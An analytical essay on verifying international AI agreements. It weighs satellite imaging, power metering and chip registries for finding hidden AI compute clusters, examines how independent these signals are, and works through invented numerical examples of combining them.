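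More frequent images would shorten these gaps but cost more. Cloud and smoke can also block ordinary cameras for long periods in some regions. Radar satellites can take images through cloud, but the Federation of American Scientists lists their use on data centres as a subject for further research.

#### Hidden or unfamiliar buildings

Some large data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Amazon's standard building is one of these, and it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. Other sites don't look like conventional data centres. According to 404 Media, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio is partly in weatherproof tents.

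Chips moved into an existing industrial building are harder still to detect, because the building may already have a substation and cooling towers for its ordinary work. Scher and Thiergart think satellites may struggle to tell data centres from other industrial buildings, and are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Analysts would also see no land clearing or new roof. They could look for added cooling, but only if they had earlier images to compare.

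An underground site still has to get rid of its heat, and digging it takes months of visible work. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how small a data centre could be found with these methods, and they warn that concealment can suppress the signals.

Water hides heat better than soil or concrete. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* finds that thermal detection of a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, producing 150–200 MW of heat, is unlikely except in shallow, calm water. Construction would be easier to spot, because it would require the kind of shipyard that can build full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries have, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Repairs would be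 another obstacle, since one of Meta's large training runs on land was interrupted about every three hours. The paper considers an underground or industrially disguised site a more likely way to evade a treaty.

#### The chips inside

Omaha also shows how little the outside of a building reveals about its chips. Epoch AI assigns the same 79 MW of IT power to each of the three completed buildings, but estimates that they have the computing capacity of 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100 chips. The estimate for the newest building is nearly three times that for the oldest because Epoch AI assumes that Google filled it with newer chips. Satellite images can't confirm that assumption or show whether Google later replaced the chips in the older buildings.

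## Small clusters and the argument for tracking chips first

Power readings and satellite images both reveal less about smaller sites. This is a problem for compute-based rules, because the case for them often starts from the idea that nobody can hide large-scale training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gave an early version of this argument. An AI supercomputer has tens of thousands of chips and draws up to dozens of megawatts. Its building can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and the developer needs permits and a large power supply.

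The argument has four premises:

1. Large-scale training needs many AI chips.
2. The chips have to sit together.
3. A site with that many chips draws a conspicuous amount of power.
4. Somebody notices a conspicuous site.

Sastry and colleagues warned that some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial facilities, and that decentralised training could make AI supercomputers harder to detect.

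### Testing the premises

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 90 days on 32,000 H100s and would take about 19 months on 5,000, so finishing it quickly requires many chips. But "large-scale" can mean large compared with frontier training runs or large enough to produce a particular dangerous capability. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, now has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in two days. Anyone secretly trying to build the world's most capable model would therefore need a bigger site every year. Because algorithms are improving, someone who wanted only a particular dangerous capability could use a smaller site each year.

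Companies today prefer to keep their training chips together, but they can spread training over separate sites at added cost. Epoch AI expects them to build multi-gigawatt data centres before they resort to this, but that forecast is about companies with no reason to hide their training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect a state that was breaking a treaty to accept the extra cost. Ansari reports that it is unclear whether training with little communication between sites can keep up with the frontier, but thinks that continued progress could make frontier training physically undetectable within a decade.

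*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers how governments could respond. They could lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, though this would make chip tracking harder and more intrusive. They could also limit the memory of these clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. A competent adversary might evade the traffic checks.

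Some clusters large enough to matter draw too little power to stand out. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Cooling would bring the total to around 8 MW. Such a cluster could pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in two months. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity, so this load would look normal in hundreds of buildings.

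There is little direct evidence on whether people notice conspicuous sites. Parshall assumes that a single large data centre is easy to identify, which is probably right for the very largest. But most of the sites that open-source researchers have found belong to companies that announced them or applied for permits, so we can't infer from them how often a hidden site would be found. Epoch AI told 404 Media that large data centres are more likely to be reported, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI compute. Finding a building also doesn't reveal who is using it, since cloud companies sometimes keep their customers secret.

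### Where detection breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if nobody is trying to hide them, facilities are mostly detectable from outside down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that. If the operator actively conceals the site, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

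The table shows that sites below this boundary could still do a good deal of training. The power figures use their ratio of 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents. The counts are 2023 estimates by Pilz and Heim, which predate most of the recent construction.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Data centres at least this large, worldwide | Time to perform 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | About 140 | 3 days |
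| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open analysis, the image classifier described earlier. They say it shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish the smallest site anyone could find. Intelligence agencies, or researchers who put more effort into small sites, may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten describe active concealment as under-investigated, so the range for concealed sites is even less certain. It is best read as a judgement about what nobody can currently rule out.

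The boundary is also a limit on heat, because cooling equipment makes a large site stand out. With the newer chips at Colossus 2, 10 MW supports about 9,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 per cent a year. If that continues, a 10 MW site built in two years could hold about 18,000 H100-equivalents. A search that found every site above 10 MW would then miss clusters twice as powerful as the ones it misses today.

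### How fast the necessary site shrinks

Better algorithms probably matter more than better chips, but nobody knows precisely how fast they are improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives only its writer's views, Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours a halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and found a yearly factor of 16 or 60, depending on how it combined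 the results.

The next table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, or a 90-day run on 32,000 H100-equivalents drawing 32 MW. For each later year, it divides the number of chips by the yearly algorithmic gain, and the power by both that gain and 1.4 for better hardware.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 16,000 (11 MW) | 8,000 (4 MW) | 4,000 (1.5 MW) |
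| 3× | 10,700 (8 MW) | 3,600 (1.8 MW) | 1,200 (0.4 MW) |
| 10× | 3,200 (2.3 MW) | 320 (0.2 MW) | 32 (0.01 MW) |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the site drops below 10 MW in about 14 months. It takes 10 months at a rate of 3 and 5 months at a rate of 10.

I would not put much weight on the bottom right of that table.

The smallest figures assume that efficiency gains measured on large training runs also apply to small ones, which may not be true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as the training run gets bigger. In one of its comparisons, which Ho describes, a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer confined to a small cluster would therefore benefit less. A weakness of the study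 is that its experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and it extrapolated from there to 10²³.

Ho also thinks much of the gain probably comes from better data, including text generated by stronger models. A secret developer could benefit from such text only while someone else was training stronger models and making their output available. A treaty that stopped frontier training would therefore slow the shrinkage somewhat. Barnett would also restrict research into more efficient training, as would Scher and colleagues.

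The hardware gain has a different limit because it requires new chips, which a working registry would make difficult to obtain. Without the 1.4 factor, the site in the middle row would still need 3.6 MW after two years instead of 1.8.

### The case for starting with chips

Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should prioritise chips over data centres. They doubt that anyone can reliably detect every data centre that matters, since a state that already had 5,000 chips could probably hide them. The chips are not very distinctive, and some need only air cooling.

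They also argue that chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate. If states had to declare every data centre above 5 MW, the list would include buildings that run classified government networks, and governments might refuse to let inspectors in. Most of the other buildings would be irrelevant. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 figure that more than 80 per cent of data-centre power goes to non-AI work, though the share is probably lower now. Inspectors who did get in would spend their time looking for AI chips, so it might be simpler to track the chips from the start.

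Finally, they point out that fewer than 20 fabrication plants make AI chips, compared with hundreds or thousands of data centres large enough to need a visit. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect chip tracking to keep working as the compute threshold falls, because each chip has a record from the factory onward, whatever size of cluster it ends up in. Stealing a few chips in transit is easier than stealing many, but they see no particular cluster size at which tracking stops working. A secret chip factory might become feasible if the threshold fell far enough, but it would still be easier to find than the small clusters it supplied.

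Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that a registry would not need to check every chip. A frontier training run uses so many that random audits would probably reveal the diversion. The number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip is roughly

*k* ≈ 3 ÷ *f*

where *f* is the share of registered chips that someone has diverted. In a registry of 10 million chips, inspectors would need about 940 checks to detect the loss of 32,000 chips, 6,000 checks for 5,000 chips and 94,000 checks for 320. The cost rises steeply for small clusters, but inspectors can check many chips on one visit.

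Record-keeping errors would complicate the audit. If one entry in a thousand were wrong for innocent reasons, the 6,000 checks would turn up about six such errors and three diverted chips, and inspectors would have to investigate all nine.

### What chip tracking leaves out

An audit can detect that a chip is missing only if the chip was registered. Barnett considers tracking new chips much easier than tracking those already sold. Smuggled chips may have left no formal records, and governments may refuse to register chips in military data centres. States that expect a ban might also stockpile chips before it takes effect. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips already have no known owner in existing records, and a registry would also lack most of Huawei's chips unless China joined.

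Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, today's chips will be 16 per cent of it in two years and 6 per cent in three, so an unregistered stockpile would become less useful for competing at the frontier. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, each chip that still works could do the equivalent of 27 times as much training after three years. If a treaty is meant to prevent a fixed capability, old chips would therefore become more dangerous until they wear out.

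New chips can also go missing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) notes that manufacturers make millions of AI chips a year and that these are easy to carry. It calls for customs checks, routine audits and possibly surprise inspections, and warns that a chain of custody without credible verification could become merely symbolic. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips throughout their lives, but suggest that users of small quantities could be exempt. That exemption would have to shrink as small clusters became more capable.

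Even a perfect registry could show only that chips were missing and where they were last recorded. Finding them takes evidence about particular sites. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a state could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site and inspectors would get access within 24 hours, but each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the treaty's council changed the limit. If inspectors had only a list of 500 possible data centres, 20 visits would cover 4 per cent of them. They would first need to narrow the list using electricity records, satellite images or an informant.

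Scher and Thiergart conclude that international agreements would benefit from monitoring both chips and data-centre construction. They think monitoring data centres alone may be enough for domestic regulation, where operators are less likely to try hard to hide. Between rival states, they would put more emphasis on chips.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, if every new chip goes to a monitored facility, verifiers need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement begins, because no more chips can reach those sites afterwards. They expect this search to fail first, but they don't conclude that research should concentrate on it, since progress may be easier on tracking new chips and monitoring known ones.

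## When two signals are independent

A verifier with 20 challenge inspections a year would want more than one kind of evidence against a site before spending one of them on it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that combining methods that are independent of each other will raise the detection probability, but they don't define independence. The word can mean at least four things:

- Error independence: whatever the truth about a site, an error in one signal makes an error in the other no likelier. Statisticians call this conditional independence.
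- Source independence: the signals start from different measurements or records.
- Operator independence: neither signal needs the operator to report honestly, or to report at all.
- Concealment independence: no single act of hiding defeats both signals.

Two signals can be independent in one way but not in another. Images from two satellite companies come from separate sources and don't require the operator's cooperation, but the same disguise can hide a site from both. Different departments compile a company's chip inventory and its accounts, so mistakes in the two may be unrelated, but the chief executive can order both to be falsified.

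### Errors that occur together

Doctors who use two tests for the same disease face a similar problem. Two tests have independent misses if

P(second test misses | first test misses, disease present) = P(second test misses | disease present)

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls this a strong assumption. It is more doubtful when both tests detect the same biological process, because a false negative on one may then make a false negative on the other more likely, as *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* points out.

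Electricity and heat are closely related signals, because a utility meter and a thermal camera measure the same energy as it enters and leaves a site. A site that draws too little power to stand out also gives off too little heat to stand out. The two signals also share false alarms, since a bitcoin mine resembles an AI cluster in both.

Most of the physical signals are linked by site size, so they tend to miss the same small sites. Suppose there are 100 hidden sites, half of them large and half small, and that a satellite search and a power search each find 90 per cent of the large ones and 10 per cent of the small ones. Each search finds 50 sites. But 45 of the 50 sites that the satellite search misses are small, so the power search should find only about nine of those 50, or 18 per cent. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine, where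 positive dependence makes the second test less sensitive among patients who tested negative on the first. A verifier can remove much of this dependence by treating large and small sites separately, but the small ones remain just as hard to find.

Nobody knows how strongly the real signals depend on each other. Researchers have mostly tested them one at a time, with Clymer's classifier on satellite images, Parshall's screens on meter data, and Kimpson and colleagues' tracker on simulated power data. The review of diagnostic tests warns that joint error rates are hard to estimate from studies of each test in isolation. To measure this, researchers would have to run two methods on the same sites, including small ones, and count how often both failed. They could use ordinary data centres whose locations are already public.

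### Estimates that share a source

It is easy to lose track of whether sources are independent when one estimate is derived from another. Epoch AI often gets a cooling-unit count, a power figure and a chip count from a single satellite image. The power figure is an interpretation of the image, so it cannot corroborate the image.

The chip count cannot confirm the power figure either. The two formulas are the same equation rearranged:

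chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

IT power = chips × IT power per chip

Converting a power estimate to a chip count and back returns the original number, whether or not it was right. When Epoch AI mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers, its model gave a power estimate of 1.5 GW. At Colossus 2's rate of 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent, that converts to almost 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Converting back at the same rate gives 1.5 GW again, so the two figures would have agreed perfectly despite the mistake. The size of the building revealed the mistake because it didn't depend on the cooling formula.

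A chip count can help check a cooling-based power estimate if the count comes from a separate source. Epoch AI considers power estimates based on a known number of chips more trustworthy than those based on cooling, and uses them to test the cooling-based ones. The known number usually comes from the company, so the check has a separate source but still relies on the operator. That is reasonable at an announced site, but an undeclared site has no company figure to use.

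Even company figures can share an origin. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power capacity of the Stargate site in Abilene, some taken from direct reports and others calculated with its cooling and chip models. One of its documents on the site, a 2024 report by the developer Crusoe, contains both a power capacity and a number of chips. If Crusoe calculated one from the other, an estimate based on its chip count would match its stated power without adding any evidence. The cooling units, substations and gas turbines visible at the site are better checks on Crusoe's figures.

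Two measurements from one photograph can be useful. At Colossus 2, the cooling equipment and the gas turbines gave similar estimates of the site's power. An analyst who misjudged the capacity of a fan would not misjudge a turbine for the same reason, so the errors in converting equipment to power are mostly separate. But an operator sizes both systems for the computers it plans to install. In a half-empty building, estimates based on the cooling, turbines, substation and permits would all overstate current use.

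The estimate that Epoch AI's map covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity compares two figures that are only partly independent. The world total comes from Epoch AI's chip sales data. The capacity at each site often depends on which chips its owner seems to have been buying, according to ownership data that Epoch AI built largely on the same sales estimates. An error in the mix of chips could therefore raise or lower both figures and leave the percentage looking sensible. The power figures at the sites come from other evidence, so the comparison isn't fully circular, but it is a weaker test than two separate counts would be.

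Intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when one claim reaches them by several routes and looks like several claims. This is a particular risk for open-source researchers, because news stories, third-party databases and social media posts about a data centre may all repeat one company announcement. Before counting sources, an analyst has to trace each one back to whoever made the observation.

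### Tracking that depends on the chip

Vendor location tracking is only partly independent of the chip's owner, even though the vendor runs the servers. The owner cannot speed up the signals that the ping method times, but everything else depends on the chip, which has to stay connected, run the right software and keep its signing key secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that someone could fake a location by tampering with the chip, and that current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent this.

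Vendor tracking and attestation should count as one signal when looking for undeclared compute. If a vendor's tracking locates 5,000 chips in Malaysia and the chips' own signed reports give the same location, the verifier learns little from the second report, because one compromise of the chips could falsify both and disconnecting the chips would end both. A customs record or a visit to the building would be an independent second signal. According to Tavenner, the Bureau of Industry and Security already uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and overseas checks to look for diverted chips. Of these, intelligence and overseas checks probably depend least on what the suspected company says.

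A power meter is less clearly independent of the operator. Kimpson and colleagues propose one that the operator cannot alter, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the operator to report honestly. But the verifier still needs the operator's permission to enter the site, first to install the meter and again to list the harmless equipment that produces its own rhythms in the power data. With a sensor at a nearby substation, the verifier would depend on the utility instead.

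### Records under one government

Whether the utility counts as independent depends on who is hiding the chips. If a company is hiding them from its national regulator, the utility, the customs service and the local permit office are separate organisations with no reason to help the company. The company could falsify its permit applications and customs declarations because it writes them itself, but it doesn't control the meter readings.

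If the government is hiding the chips from a rival, all three organisations answer to that government. One order could alter the customs entry, withhold the permit and remove the account from the utility's files. A foreign verifier who received three matching records would have, in effect, one statement by one government. Baker and colleagues design their scheme for this situation, in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users may all collude in a coordinated government effort. They note that this rules out many of the usual ways of gaining assurance, which rely on trusting at least one of those parties. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

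Even then, the records have some value. Officials in several offices would have to keep the false versions consistent for years, and any of them could reveal the deception. A verifier can also look for another government's record of the same activity. The gap between Malaysia's exports and China's imports was informative because no single government compiled both figures. Sales records from a foreign chipmaker have the same advantage, which disappears for chips that a country makes for itself.

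### When hiding from one signal strengthens another

An operator that generates its own electricity does not appear in the utility's meter data, but it has to install turbines or engines, bring in fuel and release more heat on the site. At Colossus 2, analysts counted the turbines from above while the site had no grid supply.

Two tests are negatively dependent when the second is more likely to detect a case that the first missed than one it caught. This is better for the verifier than independence. For example, sites missing from the utility's data because they run on their own turbines should be easier than average to notice in satellite images.

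A network of small clusters involves a similar trade-off. Parshall estimates that one technician might be able to maintain about 130 sites of 16 chips each if they were close together, but the sites would then put the load of thousands of households on one part of the grid. Spreading them out would weaken the power signal, but more people would have to know about the project.

The benefit has limits. A generator for one 16-chip cluster would look like a shop's backup generator. Parshall thinks about fifty US industrial sites could absorb a 32 MW cluster, and about half of those sites generate their own power. A cluster at one of these self-powered sites might need neither new grid power nor new turbines. The remaining evidence would be in the site's production and generation figures, which the host itself reports.

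The table applies the four tests to each signal. Because a signal can only be independent of another signal, the second and last columns list which other signals are likely to fail at the same time.

| Signal | Errors likely to match | Original source | Operator's part | One act that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Ownership estimates based on them | Chipmakers and sellers | None at the factory; buyers give their own names | Buying through a front company, which also corrupts customs records |
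| Customs records | Sales records | Governments at each end | Traders fill in the forms | A government order, which could also cover permits and utility data |
| Vendor location tracking | Attestation | The chip and its software | Must keep chips connected and intact | Disconnecting the chips, which also ends attestation |
| Utility meter readings | Thermal images | The utility | None | On-site generation, which adds visible equipment |
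| Training rhythm | Other readings from the same meter | Site meter or grid sensor | Must give access for a site meter | Power smoothing, which leaves total energy and heat unchanged |
| Building permits | Company announcements | The operator's application | Writes the application | A government order, as for customs records |
| Visible buildings and cooling | Power and chip estimates from the same images | Satellite images | None | Using an existing industrial plant, which also weakens heat and power signals |
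| Thermal images | Utility meter readings | Satellite images | None | Using an existing industrial plant, as above |

A foreign chipmaker's sales records and satellite images are the most independent pair. Their errors have little in common, neither requires the operator's cooperation, and buying chips through a front company does not hide a building. However, sales records can suggest that 5,000 chips are missing, and an image can suggest that a building holds a data centre, but neither connects the chips to the building. Power and heat data are much less independent of each other, but they can cover the same site on the same day.

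### Are satellites and power only supplements?

Baker and colleagues would give outside evidence a minor role, no matter which signals a verifier paired. They list 15 supplementary mechanisms, including satellite images, open-source research, financial audits and the coarse classification of computing work from its power draw. They put a mechanism on this list if it was very limited in scope, or if a cheat could clearly get around it even when the verifier used it well. For their main layers, by contrast, they could outline a plausible defence against every circumvention tactic they had identified.

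A state can hide a data centre from satellites by putting it underwater, underground or inside another kind of building. Baker and colleagues argue that power classification is too coarse because, although it may separate training from inference, it cannot distinguish permitted training from forbidden training.

The complaint about scope matters less in a search for hidden sites, where nobody expects an image to establish what a cluster has computed. In later work with Kimpson and colleagues, lead author Mauricio Baker is more positive about power data, describing power metering as a promising part of verification. But that result comes from simulations of a monitored facility, so it doesn't support using power data to find unknown ones.

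Circumvention is the serious objection, but Baker and colleagues themselves say that avoiding a weak mechanism may expose the operator to a stronger one. For example, a state that builds underwater to escape satellites has to hire one of the few companies with the right experience, whose employees might then inform on it. They acknowledge that the state might prefer an underground site or a disguised building, but expect those to cost more and involve more accomplices than building in the open.

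*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* examines the example in detail and largely supports it. Observers can compare radar images with ships' tracking signals to spot cable-laying vessels that have switched off their transponders. Protecting the site also attracts attention, because a state that closed waters to fishing boats or refused seabed sensors would be asked why.

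The same paper is much less reassuring about disguised buildings. Chips can arrive at an ordinary industrial site in ordinary shipments, workers can come and go unnoticed, and there is little construction to see. Avoiding satellites this way creates the least new evidence, and a cheat who compares the options will choose it, so this is the case the qualification has to cover.

Staff could still reveal the cluster. The Meta training run used 16,384 chips and was interrupted about every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 5,000 would have one about every ten hours. Not all of them would need a technician, but somebody has to be available, and the factory's managers and electricians would probably know about the cluster too. Baker and colleagues concede that a violator could rely on a small, closely watched team, and that AI may reduce the number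 of people a project needs. The whistleblower programmes in their example are hypothetical, and important parts, such as regular meetings with employees, need the cooperation of the state being checked.

Their ranking therefore seems right for a state that already owns suitable factories and can keep its staff quiet. It is too harsh for a company hiding from its own government, because the company cannot order the utility to delete an account and its employees can go to the regulator. Dropping satellite surveillance would be a mistake even against a state, because the state could then openly build a data centre of any size instead of fitting its chips into the power supply and cooling of an existing plant.

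## Combining the signals to find a hidden cluster

Suppose chip records show that a country has 8,000 more H100s than anyone has declared. A verifier would then know how many chips to look for, and could use power consumption and building footprints to judge where they might be. An inspector would still have to find out what is at those sites.

The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) describes a similar division in nuclear verification between two related tasks, detecting undeclared stocks and reducing the uncertainties in a state's declarations that could hide them. The second task matters for chips too. If a state declares 200,000 chips and the count could be off by 5 per cent, another 10,000 could exist without contradicting the declaration.

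Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police forces in the member countries work together to locate existing chips. They would combine supply-chain tracking, compulsory reporting, open sources, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers.

### From missing chips to a list of sites

A search could go in this order:

1. Work out the unaccounted remainder for one country, by chip model if the records allow it.
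2. Convert the remainder into an electrical load.
3. List the sites that could supply and cool a load of that size.
4. Remove the sites whose electricity use has a confirmed explanation.
5. Check the others with a signal that tends to fail for different reasons.
6. At declared data centres, compare the metered power with the registered chips.
7. Inspect the most suspicious sites, subtract any chips found from the remainder, and start again.

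The number of chips that analysts cannot trace limits how large a hidden cluster can be. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million untraced chips, and they treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A worldwide bound this loose cannot guide a search, but the bound could be much tighter for a single country with good customs records and few chip buyers.

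*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparing a region's imports of AI chips with what its declared facilities need, and treating a sudden rise far above that need as a sign of non-compliance. This seems too strong, since a company may stock up months before a building opens, but such a rise would be a good reason to search that region first.

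The 8,000 missing H100s would draw about 12 MW in total, assuming about 1 kW for each working chip, another 14 per cent for networks and storage, and an overhead factor of 1.3. This total doesn't show how large each site is. If the chips were split evenly among ten sites, each site would draw about 1.2 MW, and the list of possible sites would be far longer than for a single 12 MW site.

A domestic regulator could begin its search with utility accounts. A rival state would have to begin with satellites, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider most useful as a first filter for sites of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, with other measures to corroborate them. The order in which the signals are checked doesn't change how suspicious a site looks at the end, but it does affect the cost. At $300 per square kilometre, sharp images of 10,000 one-kilometre squares would cost $3 million. If meter data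 had already cut the candidates to 500 squares, the images would cost $150,000.

A list drawn only from utility accounts would leave out any site that generates its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, while the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A state could therefore power a very large cluster without using the grid. To find such a site, the verifier would have to use satellite images to add suspicious buildings to the list, as well as to check sites already on it.

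### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a verifier knows that one of 10,000 listed sites contains a hidden cluster. A satellite test detects 90 per cent of hidden clusters, and a test based on electrical load detects 80 per cent. Each test wrongly flags 5 per cent of sites without one.

The satellite test alone flags about 500 innocent sites. If the two tests are conditionally independent, the load test flags 5 per cent of those 500, so about 25 innocent sites fail both. The hidden site has a 72 per cent chance of being flagged by both (0.9 × 0.8). The chance that any particular doubly flagged site is the hidden one is therefore

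0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 25) ≈ 3 per cent

Multiplying odds gives the same result. Before any test, the odds that a given site is the hidden one are 1 to 9,999. A satellite flag multiplies them by 18, because the test is 18 times as likely to flag a hidden site as an innocent one (90 ÷ 5). A load flag multiplies them by 16. Together, the two flags multiply the odds by 288, to about 1 to 35.

Now suppose the load test flags the same 500 innocent sites as the satellite test. A site that fails both tests then has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being the hidden one, almost the same as if it had failed the satellite test alone.

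| Tests a site has to fail | Innocent sites flagged | Chance of flagging the hidden site | Chance a flagged site is the hidden one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite only | 500 | 90% | 0.2% |
| Satellite and load, independent | 25 | 72% | 3% |
| Satellite and load, partly dependent | 100 | 72% | 0.7% |
| Satellite and load, one repeating the other | 500 | 80% | 0.2% |
| Satellite, load and another independent test | 1 | 50% | 29% |

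In the partly dependent case, the load test flags a fifth of the satellite test's false alarms instead of a twentieth. This could easily happen, because a bitcoin mine looks like an AI cluster on both tests. The extra test in the last row catches 70 per cent of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites.

Three per cent is low but enough to make inspection feasible. With the 20 challenge inspections a year that Scher and colleagues would allow against one country, inspectors could visit most of the 26 doubly flagged sites and would have about a 55 per cent chance of finding the cluster. If one test only repeated the other, 20 visits would give them about a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Visiting 20 of the 10,000 sites at random would give them a 0.2 per cent chance.

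Requiring both flags misses 28 per cent of hidden clusters. Pursuing every site that either test flags would catch 98 per cent of them, but the verifier would also have to investigate about 975 sites that have no hidden cluster. The stricter rule suits a treaty that allows few inspections, while a regulator who can rule out most sites by phoning the utility could use the looser one.

The example also assumes that a hidden cluster exists, which chip records can help test. If the records left only a 10 per cent chance that one existed, a doubly flagged site would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being it. A large, well-measured remainder of unaccounted-for chips would raise that figure back towards 3 per cent.

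If inspectors visit every site flagged by both tests, miss nothing, and find no cluster, the chance that one exists somewhere on the list falls from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. It would fall much less for small clusters, because nobody has shown that either test can catch close to 80 or 90 per cent of them.

### Comparing a site's power with its registered chips

The largest loads on the list will often be declared data centres. For these, the verifier can check whether the registered chips could use that much electricity. Wasil and colleagues mention a similar comparison in economics, where researchers have used gaps between China's reported growth and its energy consumption to argue that the growth figures were exaggerated.

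Parshall suggests that combining grid data with meters inside declared facilities could place tight limits on how much undeclared compute those facilities contain, but leaves this for future work. Another invented example illustrates roughly how tight those limits could be.

A data centre has registered 20,000 H100s. In normal heavy use, by the same factors as before, they should draw

20,000 × 1 kW × 1.14 × 1.3 ≈ 30 MW

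A site that has declared all its chips could draw more power, about 44 MW, if every server ran at its full rating of 1.28 kW per chip and the overhead factor were 1.5.

If the site's power draw averages 40 MW, a third more than expected, inefficient cooling and unusually heavy server loads could explain the excess. An average of 50 MW would require about 2,800 more H100s than the site has registered, even under the assumptions most generous to the operator, and 13,700 more under normal assumptions.

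An operator who knew the limit could stay below it. The next table shows how many undeclared H100s could run at this site without raising the meter reading above the highest level an honest operator could produce.

| What the verifier knows besides the number of chips | Highest honest reading | H100s that could be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44 MW | 9,500 |
| The overhead factor, measured at 1.3 | 38 MW | 5,600 |
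| Also the average draw per chip, to within 5% | 31 MW | 1,000 |

With only the utility's meter to check, the operator could hide nearly three times the 3,200 H100s needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Separate meters on the cooling equipment would lower the number that could be hidden to 5,600, which is still more than the run needs. The test becomes useful against a 3,200-chip cluster only if the verifier also knows how heavily the registered chips are being used, which requires equipment or records inside the building. Meter error matters little, because 0.5 per cent of a 30 MW reading is the power draw of only about 100 H100s.

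These figures assume that the registered chips are busy. If the operator leaves some idle, undeclared chips can use their share of the power. A normal power reading therefore doesn't rule out undeclared chips, and someone still has to count the chips on site. The comparison is also much weaker for a small site in an ordinary building, where Parshall expects cooling to add between 30 and 110 per cent.

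A power reading can also be too low for the number of registered chips. If the same data centre averaged 12 MW, more than half of its registered chips might be idle, still in their boxes, or somewhere else. A low reading may be more useful than a high one for finding a hidden cluster, because it points to a named owner whose chips are unaccounted for.

### A real mismatch

The Megaspeed case depends on a comparison of this kind. US officials noticed a gap between the company's chip imports and its disclosed data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Crypto News Navigator reports that more than half of the imports were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, and that most of those had arrived over six months earlier. When Nvidia's staff visited the data centres, they saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips.

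An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the stock in those warehouses made up the difference. Counting serial numbers would settle that in a few days.

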